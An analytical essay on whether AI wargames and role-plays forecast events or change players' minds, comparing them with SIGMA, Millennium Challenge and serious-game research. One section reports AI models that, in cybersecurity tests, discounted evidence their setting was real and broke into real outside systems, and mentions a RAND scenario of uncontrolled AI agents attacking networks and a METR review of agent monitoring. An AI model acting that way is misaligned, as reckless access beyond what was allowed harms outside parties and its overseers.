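In 2022, Joshua Kertzer of Harvard analysed 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public. He concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. This finding is helpful, but responding to an experimental treatment is different from playing the Chinese president for an afternoon.

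According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, facilitators of Intelligence Rising, the role-play of a race between states and companies, noticed that even American players had trouble switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. That is a reason to be cautious about how well they play Chinese leaders. Researchers could easily test this by running the same crisis with students, officials and China specialists, and having people who don't know which group is which compare the decisions.

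### The games that anticipated Vietnam

The best-known example of wargames predicting real events is SIGMA, a series of political and military games that the Pentagon ran from 1962 to 1967. Senior officials took part, including the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the Air Force general Curtis LeMay. The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* (1964) describes a game held that April with three teams of about 15 people. The game tested American strategies for escalating the conflict in Vietnam, and umpires decided the results using their own judgement.

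In the 1964 game, the American team bombed North Vietnam, expecting it to give in, but Hanoi sent more troops south. According to a former State Department official in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, the game ended with the bombing still under way and South Vietnam worse off than ever. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found much the same result across the series, even though the scenarios, rules and players changed. According to the Hoover Institution (2024), the games also pointed to a need for as many as 500,000 American troops and to huge discontent at home.

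This record is impressive, but not all of it is evidence about role-play. The Americans' decision to bomb was hardly a forecast, since the game existed to test such proposals. Hanoi's response is better evidence, because the players on that side could have backed down.

The effect of the bombs is a different case, because the umpires decided it. LeMay and others complained that the games gave too little weight to airpower. That was a fair objection in principle, and the way to settle it was to examine the umpires' reasoning. They judged that the Viet Cong, the insurgents in the south, needed only about 15 tons of supplies a day, which bombing could hardly stop, and analysts could check that estimate without running a game.

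According to the Hoover Institution, the games also correctly predicted the dates on which the United States would begin its bombing campaign and land marines at Da Nang. These are probably the least useful of the correct predictions, because nothing about how officials behave in a role-play could determine a date so exactly. If a game's staff picked random dates within a two-year period for 50 events that all really happened in that period, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one date was within a week of the truth. Judging such a match requires knowing how many other dates were wrong.

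The SIGMA series also got things wrong. SIGMA I-66 started from a scenario in which famine had weakened North Vietnam so much that it agreed to scale down the war. People remember SIGMA for what it got right, but the Pentagon held four or five games a year in this period, so a fair assessment would score all of them.

The officials who saw the results mostly did not act on them. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results ever got past the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to President Johnson. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies how games influence foreign policy, told the Hoover audience not to judge a game by whether it predicted the future. She values these games for showing how officials reasoned and what they believed.

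### The fleet that came back

In the summer of 2002, the US military spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined computer simulation with thousands of real troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a Persian Gulf state. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, and he attacked first, with missiles and small boats. The simulated attack sank much of the American fleet, including an aircraft carrier.

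The organisers restored the ships and continued. They also restricted Van Riper, for example by making him leave air defences exposed. He gave up his command in protest, and the American side went on to win.

Restarting was reasonable, because thousands of people had come to train and would have learned little from sitting out a lost war for two weeks. But because of the restrictions, the eventual victory provided almost no evidence about whether the American plan would work against an enemy who was free to resist it. The early defeat was more informative because it revealed a weakness in the plan, though one play by one unusually inventive commander couldn't show that a real enemy would find it.

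Any AI game facilitator can do the same thing on a smaller scale by ruling out a move that would end the game too early. A simple safeguard is to record the first result, announce the reset, and treat what follows as a second game.

Researchers have proposed stricter standards for using wargames as evidence. In *Science* in 2018, Reddie and colleagues argued for games that many people can play online, so that researchers can change one feature, such as the available weapons, and compare the results. In their work on wargames as a research method in international relations, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider emphasise how closely the setting resembles real decision-making. They also discuss how researchers should deal with recruitment, bias and how far the results apply elsewhere.

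The two approaches are hard to combine. Officials arguing around a table are more like a real cabinet, but a researcher who can get them for only one afternoon can't run a hundred versions of the game. Rubel denies that wargames can truly predict but thinks they can reveal cause and effect. That seems right mainly when somebody has varied the supposed cause, which few organisers of AI games have done.

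### AI games and the record so far

Intelligence Rising is the easiest AI game to compare with reality, because its facilitators published a list of twelve recurring patterns in October 2024.

Its clearest success is predicting the **pace of technology**. The designers made the game's technology tree move fast, and actual progress has stayed closer to it than they expected. In 2020, they built general language models and products based on them into the online version. Yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit they were still unprepared for their own gut reactions when something similar reached the public. Most forecasters did worse at predicting the pace. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress, with superforecasters and the public furthest off.

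The designers deserve the credit for this success, since players did not control the tree's pace. Other parts of the design have proved less accurate. The tree separated language from trial-and-error learning, but developers now use trial and error to train language models. The original cast of Alphabet and Tencent also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which became two of the leading developers.

**Close finishes** were common in the games, where several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. The real race is also close. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Anthropic's record on a broad index of capabilities, eight days after Anthropic's release. The most important part of the prediction, whether anyone will pull away later, is still unknown.

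**Theft of model secrets** was one of the most common events across all the games. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems while working with Chinese companies. The case matches the games, but industrial espionage is old, and most people would have predicted more of it without a game. The more dramatic version, in which a government steals the weights of the best model, is hard to check because the thief would want to keep it secret, and the victim might too.

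The facilitators' claim that policy is "typically" reactive is partly right. In the United States, much of the federal response has consisted of voluntary commitments, such as the accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. But the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. Neither example refutes the claim, since "typically" allows for exceptions.

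Before the 2024 US election, the facilitators published a more specific claim, that a transfer of power to the right in the United States could set back AI policy. Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which makes this one of their better forecasts. But the Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal the order, so a newspaper reader could have made the same forecast.

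**National blocs** have only partly formed. American companies sign agreements with the US government and often present themselves as the alternative to China. But Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell chips in China, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let it sell a fairly advanced chip there. Nobody in the games played a chip maker, so this conflict of interest had little chance to appear.

There is little evidence on **agreements**. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, but it doesn't limit what anyone may build. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called in November 2026 for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The facilitators found that late agreements tend to fail, but nobody can test that until governments sign something that would slow down a leading developer.

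Voluntary promises have been tested a little more. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and in November critics cited that decision in a statement calling the company unsafe. This resembles the games, in which competition weakened good intentions, although it involved one company's promise rather than an agreement. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Both promises will be easy to check because they have a deadline.

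### When the models got out of the test

The list of twelve patterns doesn't include the four incidents Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September 2026, in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and the Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

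RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, played in 2025, comes closest. In its scenario, AI agents that nobody controls turn out to be behind cyberattacks across the United States. Someone looking for a match could say that RAND foresaw AI attacking real systems without a human choosing the victims.

The differences are large, however. Nobody knew the goals of RAND's fictional agents, whereas the real models were carrying out a task their testers had given them, but against the wrong targets. The obvious remedy for the real incidents was to check the network settings.

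It would be equally unfair to call Robot Insurgency a failed forecast because no such attack had happened by early 2026. RAND never claimed that one was likely. Because the designers chose the attacker, even a perfect match with real events would have been evidence about their foresight, not about role-play.

It is too early to judge many of the games' bigger predictions. The scenario in the AI Futures Project's exercise begins in April 2027. In Intelligence Rising, the losing side sometimes goes to war to stop a rival from deploying the most advanced AI, a situation no country has faced.

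### Why a list of matches is weak evidence

Suppose each of the twelve patterns is vague enough to have a 70% chance of finding support in two years of news, whether or not the games are any good. Even a worthless method would then produce about eight matches, so getting eight would not help us tell a good method from a worthless one.

Vague patterns can also fit opposite facts. The facilitators say that companies stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on a three-week test of how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. A critic can call that neglect, while a defender can point out that OpenAI gave outsiders deep access and now monitors every such run of its most capable models. Both can claim to be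 right because nobody specified beforehand what would count as neglect.

Our comparison above has the same weakness, because we chose the events after they had happened. Someone more skeptical of these games could have chosen different ones.

The remedy is to turn each pattern into a statement that can turn out false, with a date and a person to judge it:

| Pattern from the games | A version that could fail |
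|---|---|
| Companies neglect safety in private | At least two of the six companies have no outside auditor on 1 January 2027 |
| Governments react late | Congress passes no binding law on the most advanced models before 2028 |
| States steal model weights | A developer or government publicly confirms such a theft before 2028 |
| Late agreements fail | If the US and China agree to limit AI training, one accuses the other of cheating within a year |

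After each game, players would write down a probability for every statement, and the organisers would publish the figures before anyone knew the answers. A common way to score them is the Brier score,

(*p* − *x*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and 0.64 if it doesn't happen. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a group of players who average more than that would have done better to say they had no idea.

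The players' score means little without a comparison. The organisers should also collect forecasts from similar people who read the same briefing but didn't play, and record the odds on a prediction market, where people bet on events. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) explains that a contract priced at 30 cents on such a market means the crowd sees a 30% chance. If the players outperform neither the non-players nor the market, the game may still have been worth playing, but not as a way to forecast.

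Organisers should also record what happens in the games, because players' decisions in character and their opinions afterwards are separate forecasts. Green's results suggest that the decisions could be more accurate. In one of his examples, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, acted out how rival generators would behave in a new market. They ignored the result because it contradicted their beliefs. A manager later said that the role-play had predicted what happened, and that ignoring it had hurt the company.

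This would take time. If role-play is right 62% of the time and unaided judgement 31%, a study needs roughly 37 questions for each method to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It needs about 130 for each to distinguish role-play from structured analogies, which are right 45% of the time. No single AI game produces that many, but RAND has run hundreds of sessions. If each group had recorded one dated forecast, researchers could have begun scoring them by now.

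## Do players learn from these games, and do they act differently afterwards?

A game that forecasts badly can still be worth playing if the players learn from it. People who say a game "worked" may mean that players enjoyed it, knew more afterwards, changed their minds, or made different decisions at work months later. For AI games, there is plenty of evidence that players enjoy them, but only a little about whether they learn from them. The evidence on whether players change their minds is mostly anecdotal, and there is almost none on whether they make different decisions. Researchers have tested serious games about other topics, such as health and disinformation, much more thoroughly.

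### What players of AI games report

*Age of Intelligence* is a megagame, a large role-play for many teams at once, about AI and ethics. Thirty students, university staff and other professionals spent about four hours playing nations, technology companies, journalists and activists, or helping to run the game. In *Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education*, Palha, Bouwer and colleagues report the answers of the 28 who filled in a questionnaire. Several found the game very immersive, and one wrote "I had a blast!" But when asked how much they had learned about AI and ethics, 11 said they had learned something, 10 a little, 7 nothing and none a lot.

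Answers to more detailed questions were similar. After the game, 43% agreed that they could describe an ethical issue about transparency, and another 36% said they already knew this. Only 21% agreed that they could explain and justify ways to reduce the ethical risks of AI, while 46% disagreed. Players were judging their own learning, and there was no test or comparison group. People tend to rate an event generously if they enjoyed it, so these modest results probably don't understate what players learned.

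The public evidence for Intelligence Rising is thinner. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report the facilitators' impression that big changes in players' beliefs are possible. They refer to a forthcoming evaluation by Lara Mani and others, which does not seem to have appeared as of December 2026. CSER says that papers based on the team's surveys of players will appear "shortly".

Academic papers are often late, so the delay doesn't suggest that the results were bad. But for now the claim depends on the memories of the game's designers, who wanted it to change minds. Individual players have also described changing their views, including Steven Adler after playing the AI in the AI Futures Project's exercise, but players whose views didn't change are less likely to write about it.

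*Universal Paperclips* is popular, but nobody seems to have measured how it affects its players' knowledge or beliefs. Teachers do use it. *Alignment*, a Stanford lecture by Moore and Gottlieb, links to the game in a section on existential risk. A cheap study could randomly assign a few hundred people either to play the game or to read Bostrom's original thought experiment, which takes about a minute to read. A month later, both groups would explain why an AI with a harmless-sounding goal might be dangerous. If the readers did as well as the players, teachers could assign the text instead and save their students several hours.

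### What trials in other fields have found

Many researchers have compared serious games with lectures, texts or exercises on the same subject. They usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of the players and the comparison group, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.3 means the average player scored higher than about 62% of the comparison group.

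Three reviews combine many of these comparisons. *A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games* (Wouters, van Nimwegen and colleagues, 2013) covers 39 studies, many of them about school subjects such as biology and mathematics. *A meta-analysis with examination of moderators* (2018) covers 46 experiments with educational games and simulations. *Effectiveness of Digital Serious Games on Knowledge and Attitudes in Public Health* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 randomised trials with 8,764 participants.

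| Review | Outcome | Effect size | Share of comparison group below the average player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wouters and colleagues | Learning | 0.29 | 61% |
| Wouters and colleagues | Retention, usually 1 to 5 weeks later | 0.36 | 64% |
| *A meta-analysis with examination of moderators* | Knowledge and thinking | 0.67 | 75% |
| *A meta-analysis with examination of moderators* | Feelings about learning | 0.51 | 69% |
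| *A meta-analysis with examination of moderators* | Behaviour | 0.04 | 52% |
| Huang and colleagues | Health knowledge | 0.66 | 75% |
| Huang and colleagues | Health attitudes | 0.50 | 69% |

Serious games can teach, but a review that found sizeable gains in knowledge found an effect on behaviour close to zero. Behaviour in an educational experiment differs greatly from a minister's decision in a crisis, but there is no obvious reason to expect the minister's decision to be easier to change.

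The averages also depend on what the comparison group did. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games* (Sitzmann, 2011) combined 65 comparisons involving 6,476 trainees. Those who played knew 11% more facts, scored 14% higher on practical knowledge and retained 9% more. But in some studies the comparison group received nothing in place of the game, so the players had more teaching. When the comparison group did something active, such as an assignment or a laboratory exercise, it learned more than the players. Sitzmann also found strong evidence of publication bias, meaning studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published.

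Wouters and colleagues expected the same pattern, but found that games had no clear advantage even over passive teaching such as lectures and reading. The reviews therefore disagree about which kind of teaching games compare worst with. For AI games, the natural comparison is a group of similar people who read the same briefing and argue about it for an afternoon. That is active learning, which Sitzmann found worked better than games.

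Other results from the reviews are also discouraging for AI games, because people usually play them once and often outside a course. Wouters and colleagues found an effect of 0.41 when teachers combined a game with other instruction, and 0.20 when the game was the only instruction. In the health trials, a single session had an effect of 0.43 on knowledge and 0.30 on attitudes, compared with 0.76 and 0.53 for several sessions.

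Results also vary widely from game to game. Huang and colleagues calculate that the effect on knowledge in a new trial could plausibly lie between −0.97 and 2.29, which implies roughly a one in five chance that the next health game would teach people less than the alternative. A good average for serious games therefore doesn't show that any particular game works. Researchers can also check what players learn from a health game against answers doctors already know, which they can't do for a game about the 2030s.

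### Bad News: better judgement or more suspicion?

*Bad News* is a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. A Dutch media organisation and researchers at the University of Cambridge released it in 2018. The player builds an online following by spreading disinformation, and earns badges for techniques such as impersonating experts and inventing conspiracies. The designers hoped that a weak dose of manipulation would work like a vaccine and help people resist stronger doses later. The game is a useful comparison for AI games because it teaches people about a danger by letting them cause it, as *Universal Paperclips* does, and because researchers have tested it repeatedly.

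In 2019, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden reported that about 15,000 players rated false posts as less reliable after playing *Bad News* than before. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from seeing the questions twice. The next year, they and Melisa Basol randomly assigned 198 people to play either *Bad News* or *Tetris*. The *Bad News* players became more sceptical of misinformation and more confident in their judgements than the *Tetris* players.

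The effect can fade quickly. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2021) followed players over time in three experiments. The effect lasted at least three months when players were tested regularly, but without tests in between, it had shrunk after two months and was no longer statistically significant. The repeated tests probably worked as reminders. Officials who attend an AI exercise rarely get such reminders, and the crisis they rehearsed may be years away.

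A bigger dispute is whether players learn to tell false headlines from true ones or just become suspicious of everything. Either change would lead them to rate false headlines as less reliable. The invented ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, show the difference.

| | False headlines | True headlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Afterwards, if players are more discerning | 2.4 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
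| Afterwards, if players are only more suspicious | 2.4 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

A test that uses only false headlines can't distinguish between the last two rows. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19, using a method that separates discernment from suspicion. Where the true and false items were comparable, players had become more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling true from false.

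Supporters of the approach can point to a 2025 analysis by Almog Simchon and colleagues, including van der Linden, which pooled 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants. They found that people became more discerning without becoming more suspicious in general. But the analysis covered this kind of "inoculation" in general, including videos, so it is weaker evidence about *Bad News* alone. In 2024, a team led by Johannes Leder found that players became more discerning if they practised on headlines after the game and were given the correct answers.

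AI role-plays could have the same problem, and nobody has checked. After the game of Intelligence Rising in which China's player left out of the treaty a promise not to hack, the American player might have learned to read treaties more carefully, or just become less willing to sign one. Either way, the player would say the game had taught them a lot. To find out which lesson people learn, researchers could show them a mixture of past arms control proposals, some that the other side honoured and some that it didn't, and test whether playing helps them tell the two apart.

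### Nineteen animal advocates in Warsaw

One AI game was for people who could act on what they learned. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw for a three-hour exercise run by Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings. The organisers adapted it from the AI Futures Project's exercise to see whether the movement's usual strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly.

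The scenario began in January 2029, when China introduced an AI-run system for farming caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. Over four rounds, participants played governments, AI companies, meat producers, funders, journalists and advocates. The advocates' campaigns in Africa had little effect because the chicken was cheap and easy to get. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked briefly, but after American companies built AGI, the government ordered that the strikers be fired. By the final turn, the United States and China were close to a world war and hardly anyone was thinking about animals.

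Some participants said the exercise had changed their minds. One now thought that time to influence the future for animals was running out quickly. Another thought the movement should stop relying on what had worked in the past ten years and ask what would work in the next five. Someone else observed that the animal organisations had come badly unprepared. The organisers concluded that advocates should build relationships with AI companies and plan for very large donations from newly rich employees.

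These are real changes of belief about decisions the participants actually make. But four rounds give a social movement little time to build public pressure, so slow campaigns failed partly because of the format. The earlier run of the animal version had also ended in conflict between the United States and China, but this repeated result is weaker evidence than it looks, because both runs grew out of an exercise about that rivalry. The organisers said they didn't intend the game as a prediction, and that next time they would make more of the players' actions concern animals.

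Nobody seems to have followed up on what the 19 leaders did next. A short survey a year later, asking whether anyone had moved money or staff because of the game, would have been more informative than anything participants could say on the day.

### When the lesson is right and nothing changes

An organisation can learn the right lesson from an exercise and still not act on it. Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about an influenza pandemic that began in China. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, twelve states and many hospitals took part. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died.

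A draft report from October 2019, which The New York Times published the following March, found that during the exercise federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, states were confused about how to request supplies, and the country couldn't quickly produce enough masks and other protective equipment. All of these problems recurred within months, when COVID-19 reached the United States and hospitals ran short of masks.

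The criticism is partly unfair, because the draft appeared only about three months before the first confirmed American case, too late for anyone to rebuild the supply of masks. The White House also said it had responded to the exercise with an executive order on flu vaccines. But the gaps were much older than the exercise. The national stockpile had used up most of its masks in the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. Officials needed money and a person responsible for spending it more than another demonstration of the shortage.

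The best-documented change after an AI exercise is a modest one, a voluntary playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents between companies and government. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published it in January 2025, basing it partly on two tabletop exercises about such incidents that it held in 2024, with about 150 participants in all. The agency was already preparing the playbook when it held the first exercise, which probably explains why the lessons were used.

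The US Army's plan to buy tools after its AI seminar is similar, because the Army had set the money aside beforehand. In both cases, the institution had arranged before the game to make a decision afterwards. This is a sensible way to organise an exercise, but it makes the game's influence hard to judge, because the agency would have published a playbook and the Army would have bought something anyway.

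No government appears to have documented a law, a treaty position or a limit on AI development that resulted from a game. Some influence would go unrecorded, because an official who remembers an exercise while drafting a memo is unlikely to cite it. Most AI exercises are also too recent to have affected legislation. Organisers could look for such influence by interviewing participants later, but few seem to do so.

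### How a game could mislead its players

False lessons matter more if games change what people believe and do. In an experiment published in 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter told some homeowners in Arizona about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying them. Later, 47% of those who had imagined it subscribed, compared with 20% of the rest. Advocates of role-play can cite this as evidence that imagining a future affects real decisions, but the homeowners who imagined having cable had learned nothing extra about whether it was worth the money.

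Detailed stories can also seem more likely than they are. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. Their estimate was more than three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%), although two events can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. An AI role-play may string together a breakthrough, a theft, a broken treaty, a cyberattack and a war. If each has a 70% chance of following from what came before, the whole sequence has a 17% chance, which a player who has just lived through it may find hard to believe.

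Intelligence Rising uses this effect deliberately. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, in order to shift players' expectations. Real progress has since stayed fairly close to the game's, so players who adopted its timetable were probably better prepared than those who didn't. But the game would have been just as persuasive with a wrong timetable, and players couldn't have told from playing whether it was right.

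Some people fear that a game about a race will teach players to race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports a related worry that seeing AI development as a race will push companies towards dangerous choices. There is good evidence that how a game is framed affects behaviour during the game. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) found that about two-thirds of players cooperated when a game was called the Community Game, compared with about one-third when the same game was called the Wall Street Game. A facilitator who introduces an exercise as a race is therefore likely to see more racing.

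It is much less clear whether people keep thinking this way after a game ends. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on LessWrong, describes an experiment in which 42 people estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half of them first imagined being the American president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. Imagining the crisis may have raised their estimates, but with about 21 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect an effect only if it was very large. The participants also all came from one online community that already thinks a lot about AI risk.

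Many players of AI games also come from circles already interested in AI risk. If nine of ten players arrive believing that an AI race is dangerous, and all ten leave believing it, the debrief will sound like strong agreement among experts even though the game changed only one mind. People outside the room can also be misled. The Axios article says the project "validates growing alarm among many observers" about runaway competition, but the designers had built much of that competition into the rules.

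The games may also make some players behave worse. At Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, which hosted *Age of Intelligence*, an interviewee remarked on how easily morals slip when material goals are at stake. Players who notice this about their own behaviour have learned something useful, but if they conclude that everybody cuts corners, they may find it easier to do the same.

### What a debrief can put right

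Designers can reasonably reply to much of this that officials who never play a game still have some picture of the future of AI, perhaps from films or a company's sales pitch, and nobody debriefs them on it. In the discussion after a game, the facilitator can at least explain which events came from the players and which from the rules, as Avin and colleagues did with the pace of AI progress.

In 2013, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average. But the people in those samples had mostly done a task, found out how well they did, and could do better next time. Players of AI games can't find out whether their treaty would have worked, so they have less feedback to learn from in a debrief.

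Removing a false impression is also harder than adding a true one. In an experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975), participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received scores that had nothing to do with their answers. The experimenters then told them the scores were made up. People who had received high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than people who had received low scores rated theirs. The false impression mostly disappeared when the experimenters also explained how such impressions survive.

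Telling players at the end that fast progress was an assumption may therefore achieve little. Having them retell the game with one assumption changed would probably work better. They could discuss whether the American government would still have been too late if AI had advanced half as fast, or whether anybody would still think the treaty was a mistake if the safety roll had come up differently. Players who already know the subject may benefit most from this, since research on simulations in higher education suggests that experienced learners gain more from time to reflect, while beginners gain more from examples. But retelling the game takes time, and the debrief is the easiest part to cut when an exercise overruns.

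Participants also meet people they may need to call in a real crisis. This is a plausible benefit that surveys about AI would not measure, though a good meeting could also provide it.

A trial could settle much of the argument. Half the groups would play, and the other half would read the same briefing and discuss it for the same length of time. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, researchers would need about 175 people in each half if everyone's answers were independent. But people in the same session influence one another, and if their answers become even slightly similar (a correlation of 0.1 within groups of ten), the trial would need about 33 games and 33 briefings. This is feasible, since the facilitators of Intelligence Rising and RAND have each run more games than that. It would be most useful to ask participants six months later which decisions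 they had made differently, and to check the answers with their colleagues.
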